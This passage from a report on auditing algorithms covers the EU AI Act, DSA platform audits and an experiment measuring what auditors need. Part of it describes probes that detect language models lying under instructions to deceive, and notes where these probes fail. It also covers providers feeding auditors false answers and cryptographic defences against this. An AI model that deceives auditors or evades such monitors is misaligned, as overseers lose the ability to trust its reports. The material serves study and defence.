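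If the ranking software runs on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The AI Omnibus added fines for companies that don't. Smaller providers may use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

### Who checks the software

Under the EU AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. DATUREX's *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the short official procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the software complies. It then verifies that its design process and monitoring plan for the software match that documentation.

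None of these steps requires a new test. This is the least independent kind of audit, because the company that designed the test and chose the threshold also judges the result. The steps could reveal a missing risk analysis or an undocumented change, but this lack of independence makes them much less likely to reveal a badly designed test.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in the EU database. The public entry includes the instructions for use, so outsiders should be able to read the accuracy figures the provider declares. Only public bodies have to register their use, so the database will not show which private employers use the software. But employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system.

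After selling the software, the provider must still collect information on how it performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by the software could count. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring by 2 September 2027, with a template that the AI Omnibus made voluntary. If the provider substantially modifies the software, it must repeat the conformity assessment.

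The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly in two situations. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems need one unless they have fully applied official standards. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the law for that product determines whether one is needed. If that law lets a manufacturer assess itself after applying the relevant standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied official standards or specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

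Missing standards therefore lead to more outside checks of biometric systems and some products. They don't affect hiring software, because its provider assesses itself whether or not there is a standard to follow. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) examine how the choice of procedure affects the requirements for assessors, and identify several blind spots in the rules.

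The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but little with other uses of AI. It describes the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring software without a new law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An outside assessor would be less tempted than the provider to overlook a bad result, but would still have to decide what "appropriate" means. A provider that chose and paid its own assessor could also look for a lenient one.

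### What the official standards cover so far

Harmonised standards are meant to make the Act's general wording specific. The European Commission asks two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's request limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. Providers may show compliance in some other way, though this is riskier.

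The first of these standards, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

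A quality management standard such as EN 18286 covers a provider's procedures. It can require the provider to plan its tests, name the person responsible and keep the results, but not to reach a particular accuracy or impact ratio. A provider could therefore follow the standard carefully and still sell software that fails to select most of the suitable women.

The standards on subjects closer to the software's behaviour, such as data and accuracy, have taken longer. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that in October 2025 the two organisations' boards had asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In early December, EN 18286 still appeared to be the only one with an official reference.

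Even the later standards may not contain thresholds. In a white paper, Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards define the process a provider follows and the evidence it keeps, while separate profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. A general standard would then require the provider of the ranking software to measure and record shortlisting rates by group. A profile for hiring would determine whether 0.70 was good enough, but no such profile appears to exist.

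### Whether standards bodies should choose the figures

Since 1985, EU legislators have generally set only the essential requirements in product law and left technical detail to standards bodies. This approach also makes sense for AI, partly because a standards committee can revise a test method more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. Software that ranks applicants also needs different measures from software that detects tumours, and a single figure in the Act would probably suit neither. The Commission keeps some control because it reviews the content of each standard before giving it legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*.

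Critics object to how the committees work. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* summarises a complaint by a civil society organisation. The organisation pointed out that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish their meeting minutes or the names of those involved, and argued that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the Commission's role for 14 months.

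In a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more, and suggested ways to encourage these bodies to be more open. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC and its experts contributed alongside industry to the first standard, EN 18286, from the beginning. However, the decision to give the most delayed drafts to a small group of people who were already active favoured speed over wider participation.

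The Ombudsman's findings address the complaint about procedure better than the more basic objection that some of the choices involved fall outside engineers' expertise. Engineers can determine how much weight a lift cable will bear, but they have no special expertise in deciding how many more qualified women than qualified men an employer may overlook, or whether error rates matter more than shortlisting rates. These choices determine who is harmed by the software's mistakes.

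It would be sensible for standards bodies to decide how to measure the gap and for legislators or a public authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The US Justice Department set such a limit in its settlement with Meta, though only for one company and one kind of advertisement. If the EU sets no limit, providers will continue to choose their own.

### How much sensitive data a bias test needs

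Article 10 requires the provider to look for bias, but EU data protection law generally forbids using data about ethnicity, health, religion and some other sensitive subjects. A provider therefore needs special permission to test for differences by ethnicity or disability, but not by sex or age, which are not on that list.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers and other deployers, and to providers of systems that are not high-risk. The new article already applies, so providers can start testing before their other duties begin. It allows an organisation to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if:

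- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- the organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access
- no other party receives or accesses the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
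- its records explain why the data were strictly necessary

"Strictly necessary" is difficult to apply because the amount of data a test needs depends on the size of the gap it has to find. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 5% of applicants, and the software shortlists half of everybody else. If it shortlists a share p of the group, the number of group members the provider needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + 0.5 × 0.5/19) ÷ (0.5 − p)²

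The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The formula divides by 19 because there are 19 other applicants for each member of the group.

| Share of the group shortlisted | Gap | Group members needed | Applicants whose ethnicity the provider must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | About 200 | About 4,000 |
| 45% | 5 points | About 820 | About 16,000 |
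| 48% | 2 points | About 5,150 | About 103,000 |

A provider that records the ethnicity of 4,000 people will probably miss a five-point gap between groups. Recording it for 103,000 people can reveal a two-point gap, but a data protection authority might ask why the provider needed so much sensitive data. The Act does not specify how large a gap matters, so it gives no way to decide how much data is strictly necessary. A legal threshold would settle both questions. Until there is one, the provider's safest course is to choose the smallest gap it wants to detect, write down its reasons and collect only the data needed to detect it.

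The ban on sharing can also make it hard to test a hiring model for bias. The provider built the model and has the duty to look for bias, but the employer deals with the real applicants and could ask for their ethnicity. Read literally, Article 4a prevents the employer from passing this data to the provider or to an outside auditor. The employer could run the test itself and send the provider only totals for each group, but Article 4a doesn't require it to.

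Deleting the data protects applicants but makes later checks harder. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell could follow the gap between men and women for five years because the records still existed. A company that deleted its ethnicity data after each correction could not repeat the calculation, and an authority could not easily verify it.

Estimating ethnicity from surnames and addresses, as US lenders do, would probably not avoid these restrictions, because EU law also protects data that reveal ethnicity indirectly. Article 4a also does not oblige applicants to answer. If many refuse, the provider will have the same gaps in its data as New York's auditors.

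### What authorities can inspect and how much they can fine

Each EU country must appoint a market surveillance authority, which can check high-risk systems already on sale. The authority can see a system's technical documentation and get full access, including remotely, to the data used to train and test it. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient.

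The rule on source code does not mention the trained model's parameters, which determine how the software ranks people. The code may show only how the company trained the model, but an authority might obtain the parameters under its general powers. If the company built its ranking software on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company and could order access to the system. National authorities would still supervise the employers that use the software.

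An equality body investigating discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority for a provider's documents. If these are not enough, it can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. Such a test may be the Act's best opportunity for an independent fairness audit of hiring software, but somebody must first suspect a problem.

An authority can order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. A provider that breaches its main duties also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For smaller firms the lower of the two figures applies, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €4 million is €120,000. The AI Omnibus extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. It also lets the AI Office impose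 daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that ignore its orders.

These fines could be a stronger deterrent than New York's, but only if the authorities check for violations. The AI Omnibus lists the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules.

### The delay and the exemption for older software

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for hiring software and other listed uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. With only one official standard and some authorities not yet in place, providers would have struggled to know what to do, and few people could have checked whether they complied. The delay disadvantages people who apply for jobs in the meantime, because equality law protects them from discrimination but does not oblige providers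 to look for bias in advance.

The delay could matter for much longer than 16 months because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The AI Omnibus clarifies that this exemption applies to a whole type and model. A company that first sells its ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling new copies of the same design in 2030 without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launches identical software in January 2028 must meet every requirement. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as significant changes.

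It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design, because the program may stay the same while its rankings change considerably. But providers and users of software intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the software has not changed. That would include a system like the one Barcelona's employment agency used.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

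Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected applicant, ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

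Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, the right in Article 86 does not require a decision to be fully automated. Suppose software ranks an applicant 180th out of 200, and a recruiter reads the first 20 CVs and interviews five people. The employer could argue that the GDPR's right does not apply because the recruiter made the final choice. Article 86 probably does apply, because the ranking determined which CVs the recruiter read. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it mainly helps people the GDPR does not cover.

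How much the employer has to reveal is less certain. The employer would have to say that the software ranked the applicants and that nobody read the CVs below 20th place. The wording does not expressly require the employer to say why this applicant came 180th, and the employer may not know. The provider's instructions must help employers interpret the software's output, but a general guide to the ranking may not explain one person's place in it.

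The starting date of the right to explanation in Article 86 is also disputable. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the AI Omnibus changed only the dates of obligations it specifically addresses. The Omnibus postponed the provisions on classification and on providers' and deployers' duties but did not mention Article 86, which on its face has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

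The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An employer could therefore argue that no system yet qualifies. An applicant could answer that the Act already lists the high-risk uses and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The employer's argument seems stronger, because the exemption for older systems excludes their operators from the whole Act except its bans on certain practices. The exemption could also prevent an applicant from using Article 86 after 2027 if the employer's software was already on sale and has not changed significantly.

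An employer that refuses to give an explanation may not face the fines described above, because Article 86 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry those fines. National law has to set the penalty. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any part of the Act, but it does not supervise most employers.

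## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor every year, whereas the EU AI Act lets most providers of hiring software assess themselves. The Commission can designate a service as very large once 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, visit it monthly (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Designated services include Facebook, TikTok, X, LinkedIn and AliExpress.

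In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act. They have until the end of December to comply with the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Their first audit reports should therefore be due by the end of 2027.

### What the auditor has to check

Article 37 of the Act requires each company to pay for its own audit. The auditor checks about 80 obligations, from answering reports of illegal content to labelling advertisements, along with any codes of conduct the company has signed. Four of the articles matter most for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and order what each user sees:

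- Article 27 requires a platform to state its recommenders' main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions. It must give the most significant criteria, such as a user's viewing history, and the reasons for their relative importance. It need not publish the code.
- Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.
- Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights, including how recommenders affect them.
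- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

An auditor can check a list of parameters against the code, but it is much harder to establish whether a recommender harms teenagers and whether the platform has done enough about it.

### How the auditor reaches an opinion

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how to conduct the audits. It builds on the Act's independence rules. An auditor may not sell related services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years, or accept a fee that depends on the result. A firm that audits the platform's financial accounts may still carry out this audit. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, testing environments, staff and premises, and may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

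The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. Accountants distinguish this from limited assurance, where they do less work and report only that they noticed nothing wrong.

The auditor plans the work by considering three risks: that the platform breaks a rule, that its internal controls miss the problem and that the auditor's own tests miss it too. Accountants commonly multiply these. Suppose an auditor thinks a platform is 80% likely to mishandle some complaints and that its controls are 50% likely to miss this. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor's tests can have at most a 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5% chance of missing the problem. If the platform mishandles 2% of complaints, the auditor needs a random sample of 103, because the chance that none of them was mishandled is 0.98¹⁰³, or about 12.5%. The regulation sets no such percentages, and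 auditors cannot use a similar calculation to decide how many feeds to examine for harm to elections.

The auditor must analyse the relevant algorithms, for example by studying logs and design documents. The auditor has to test them only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance or consider tests necessary. The regulation suggests testing in simulated environments, collecting data from the live service and trying to defeat its safeguards.

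For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why. The platform then publishes a reply to the auditor's recommendations and must justify rejecting any of them.

### Who the auditors are and who pays them

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

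The platform chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. The ban on fees that depend on the result stops a platform from paying extra for a favorable opinion, but a critical auditor may still lose the next contract.

### FTI's audit of X's recommenders

FTI's audit of X covered the year to 23 August 2024. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) presents the findings on X's published explanations, user settings, and X's own risk assessment. The audit team included data scientists with machine learning experience.

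| What FTI examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Explanation of main parameters | Inadequate in the terms and conditions; a separate page was neither clear nor complete enough |
| Users' ability to change their recommender option | Direct and easy to find |
| Versions without profiling | Available for every recommender except one called Conversations; X had just added that one, too late for FTI to test it properly |
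| Assessment of risks from recommenders | Not rigorous enough; X needed a full assessment of each recommender, with measures of effectiveness |
| Measures against those risks | Ineffective; X did not measure how well its controls worked and had not adapted its measures to its algorithms |

FTI also criticised how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks.

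The overall opinion was negative. FTI noted that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence it could collect in some areas. FTI's summary of findings contains no measurement of what the recommenders showed to different users, so readers learn more about X's procedures than about its feed, even from this comparatively critical audit.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the Commission was still investigating the same subject, that the obligations were unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. The last point is reasonable, but a platform could use it to avoid acting on almost any finding until an investigation and every appeal had ended.

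For the next audit, X replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. Other EU rules require companies to rotate auditors, so the change alone is not suspicious. But X could expect BDO to withhold these conclusions, because BDO belonged to an industry group that had already advised its members to do so. According to the report, which X (2025) published, X is also responsible for determining which of the Act's obligations apply to it.

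### The results so far

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

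These overall opinions are not very informative, because failing one obligation is enough to make the opinion negative. The conclusions on individual obligations were much better, with 79% positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% in 2024. A service with 80 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all.

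The next table gives the 2025 conclusions on recommenders, risks and researchers' access to data. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a recommender's main parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a version without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
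| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Give researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

In 2024, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on recommender obligations were negative, depending on the obligation, and the share then fell to zero. Platforms improved their explanations, though auditors still complained that many gave too little detail about how they weighted the parameters. Some of the improvement may also come from changes in the auditing. X received several negative conclusions when FTI audited it but none after BDO took over, and the year-on-year percentages leave out every obligation on which the auditor gave no conclusion.

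Auditors also treated similar situations differently. KPMG found that X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations, although none of the individual conclusions about X was negative. For the same reason, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

Companies were still publishing their 2026 reports at the start of December, so there is no comparable count for the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now used the Commission's July 2025 guidelines to assess how well they protected children. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for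 the second year in a row.

### What the Commission found on the same platforms

The Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine, €120 million, to X on 5 December 2025. The Commission objected to X's misleading verification badges, its public repository of advertisements and the obstacles it created for researchers seeking public data.

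FTI had concluded that the repository met the legal requirements, but warned that users might find it impractical. The Commission found that the repository lacked essential data and was hard to access. In other cases, the auditor had given no conclusion.

| Platform and subject | First audit | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X, repository of advertisements | FTI: complied | Part of the €120 million fine, December 2025 |
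| TikTok, repository of advertisements | KPMG: no conclusion | Binding commitments to improve it |
| AliExpress, systemic risks | KPMG: no conclusion | Fine of €550 million, 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram, systemic risks | EY: no conclusion | Preliminary finding of a breach, December 2026 |

According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission's decision on AliExpress found that the platform's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly, and that sellers could evade its checks by listing a product in the wrong category. Auditors assessing systemic risk could have tested for that weakness by submitting deliberately miscategorised products in a test environment.

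The case against Meta is about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still reply, and the finding may change. If the finding stands, a known problem will have persisted for years despite yearly assessments and audits.

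Auditors withheld conclusions on obligations the Commission was investigating because it might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 expressly allows auditors to skip an obligation because it is under investigation.

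The delegated regulation lets an auditor give no conclusion when reasonable assurance is impossible. But it also treats outside signs of a problem as grounds for doubt, which is supposed to lead to more testing. EY acknowledged that Meta had cooperated fully, and FTI reached conclusions about X during an open investigation. The auditors' caution is understandable, but it meant they gave no judgement on the subjects where regulators and the public most needed one.

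### Whose benchmarks the auditors use

Holznagel also argues that auditors check platforms against the platforms' own reading of the law. Article 20, for example, requires "timely" handling of users' complaints, and Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the region concerned. EY used the Act's wording as its criterion and added Facebook's definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case where EY called a definition inadequate.

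Auditors can answer that they followed the rules. The delegated regulation requires them to define their criteria "on the basis of" information from the platform, which includes its benchmarks. If an auditor doubts a benchmark that the platform has met, the conclusion under the regulation should still be positive with comments. Read literally, the regulation would allow a platform to define "timely" as 30 days, meet that target and pass with a critical remark.

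Holznagel replies that a platform's benchmarks may set the units of measurement but not determine what the law means, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act itself. The Act also outranks the delegated regulation. Auditors who interpreted the Act would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but Holznagel considers this useful while the law is new.

The auditors have a fair case on words like "timely", and the Commission could fix the problem by publishing its own figures. Their defence is much weaker on systemic risk, because a platform's own benchmark cannot establish whether the platform identified its risks appropriately or whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The same regulation requires auditors to judge both, partly by comparing the situation before and after those measures.

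In its YouTube audit, EY inspected the recommender's documentation and code and confirmed that the main parameters matched those Google had published, which is a real test of compliance with Article 27. For systemic risk, EY inspected Google's scoring criteria and thresholds, but Holznagel found no sign that it had questioned them or made its own assessment. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

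Auditors can apply outside standards, as FTI did when it used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear. The guidelines on minors now give every auditor an official benchmark for that subject, although they are not binding. No such benchmark exists for deciding how much a recommender may contribute to, for example, the spread of illegal content.

### Researchers' right to platform data

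Article 40 of the Act lets outsiders study the platforms without being hired by them. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask for data already public on a platform, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers at recognised institutions can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks. A national regulator vets each application and sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would create serious security or confidentiality problems.

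Researchers with internal data could compare what a recommender shows men with what it shows women, or what it shows teenagers with what it shows adults. They could also publish a result the platform dislikes without losing a contract. But they cannot issue an audit opinion or order changes, and they depend on the platform to supply complete data.

The detailed rules on researchers' access to internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. KPMG found that no platform had received a request for such data during the period the 2025 audits covered, so auditors could check only whether platforms had procedures ready. The 2026 audits are the first to cover a period in which researchers could request data under these rules.

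## An experiment on how much access, data and computing power auditors need

Auditors under the Digital Services Act can use a platform's testing environments, while New York's bias auditors mostly work from records of whom a tool selected. In an experiment published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from access to the model itself, compared with data and computing power.

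### How the experiment worked

The researchers replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it to carry out audits. They then varied three things:

- access, meaning how far inside the model the probe could see, from its final answers alone to its hidden layers
- data, meaning the number of queries whose answers the probe received
- computing power, meaning the number of parameters in the probe

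They tried every combination on three tasks and ran each one 64 times.

| | Fairness gap | False answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Is the answer the provider reported the model's real one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
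| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

Each classifier took five numbers as input and output yes or no. For the fairness task, one number recorded a person's group, and the researchers adjusted the training so that some classifiers treated the two groups almost equally and others treated them very differently.

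### Measuring a fairness gap

The fairness gap was the difference in how often the two groups received a yes. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, but more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

Access adds little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. The answers already contain the information the auditor needs, so the main limit is how many answers the auditor has.

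Suppose an auditor checks n people from each group, and both groups' approval rates are near 50%. The standard error of the difference between the measured rates is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A margin of 5 percentage points therefore requires n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 770 people per group.

| People checked per group | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
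| 50 | ±20 points |
| 200 | ±10 points |
| 770 | ±5 points |
| 3,070 | ±2.5 points |
| 19,200 | ±1 point |

The experiment's largest sample was 100 queries, 50 per group. With a sample that small, an auditor who simply compared the two groups' rates could miss a gap of 15 percentage points.

The result on computing power depends more on how the researchers built the probe. An auditor can subtract one approval rate from another on paper, but the probe had to learn from examples what to do with the details of every query and the distance between each pair of queries. With 100 queries, its input came to 5,450 numbers, too many for the smallest probes to handle. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

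The experiment suggests that New York's hiring audits would benefit more from fuller records than from access to the tool's inner workings, since most of the published audits lack some applicants' race or sex. In practice, though, access and data are harder to separate, because an auditor with a copy of the model can run it on as many cases as they can find, while one who depends on the company's query service may face a limit.

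An auditor with few queries can also use earlier answers to choose later queries. Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose a method for this in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. It estimates the gap and shows where in the data the gap is largest, without collecting enough information to rebuild the model. But they find a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

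### Detecting false answers

A provider may give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers. To test whether an auditor could detect this, Goyal and colleagues mixed honest answers with false ones and trained the probe to tell them apart. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

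With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of how much data or computing power it had. The raw scores behind the answers added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

This is the strongest evidence in the experiment for giving auditors deeper access, because no amount of data made up for the lack of it. But the average score with full access was only about 0.7. The researchers also trained the probe on about 1,050 models for which they knew exactly which answers were false. A real auditor would have no such examples from the company being audited.

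### Detecting lies by language models

For the third task, the researchers used existing records of language models judging whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

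| Replies available for training the probe | No hidden layer | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These scores suggest that a company could nearly make up for refusing to reveal a hidden layer by supplying about 30 times as many replies, if somebody could reliably label them as honest or not. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

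Access also helped more with some models than with others. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the text of the replies. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, so a rule based on tests of one model could require too much or too little access to another.

The researchers then tried the trained probes on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject or giving a false self-description. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model chose a different answer to a dangerous question than it did under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra training data slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive. An auditor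 rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better estimate than 0.99 of how the probes would perform in a real audit.

### How far the results apply

The small classifiers had fewer than 900 parameters each and learned from synthetic data. A real hiring tool might read whole CVs, and its records might omit many applicants' race. The language models were real, but the researchers tested them for only one purpose, using benchmark data. Many of the charts also show the best of 64 runs, whereas an auditor gets one result and cannot check it against the truth.

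The experiment tested only access to the model's scores and hidden layers. It left out documents, logs and training data, although missing logs were among the main obstacles in the Barcelona audit. The general pattern, that auditors need data to measure outcomes and access to detect dishonesty, is plausible. The exact figures depend too much on the models tested to be put into a regulation.

### Unannounced and disguised queries

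The simplest protection against dishonest answers is to send queries through the public service without announcing them. If the provider doesn't recognise the auditor, the auditor gets the same answers as customers. This requires a public service and queries that look ordinary. The auditor also has to pay fees and spend time, and sees only outputs. Auditing a lender or employer this way may also mean submitting invented applications that staff then have to process.

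Even when the provider knows about the audit, the auditor can hide which cases it checks. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) propose that both sides agree on a long list of cases. The provider records an answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then draws a random sample of cases and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without the owner learning which ones.

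This prevents the provider from tailoring its answers to the sample or changing them later, and ensures that the auditor learns only the answers in the sample. It assumes that the list resembles real cases and includes enough people from each group. The main burden is that the provider has to run its model on the whole list. Retrieval takes only about 0.03 seconds per query for a 128-megabyte database.

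The provider could still falsify answers throughout the list, so the auditor also needs some trustworthy answers for comparison. Unannounced queries to the public service can supply them. If a share s of the answers is false, and each of k comparison cases has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q × s)^k

If 5% of answers are false and q is 0.8, an auditor who compares ten cases catches the provider 34% of the time, and one who compares 50 cases does so 87% of the time. However, a mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because the provider may have updated the model in between, and language models can give different answers to the same question.

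Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to the court data ProPublica had collected, assuming that a provider wanted to hide half of a 16-point racial gap. With 50 comparison cases, the chance of detection was 68% in an ordinary audit and 90% with a disguised sample. For a set of social media posts in which the gap was below one point and the smallest group made up 8% of cases, disguising the sample raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

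The real improvement is probably smaller. The proof gives a number of false answers that is enough for a provider to pass, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. The 90% figure is also calculated as if the provider hides the whole gap, although hiding half of it would be enough to pass the audit.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a specific model produced a result from an approved input while keeping the model secret. This works even if the company knows what the auditor is checking. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' system, the company first commits to a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, and any later change to the model's parameters invalidates the earlier proofs.

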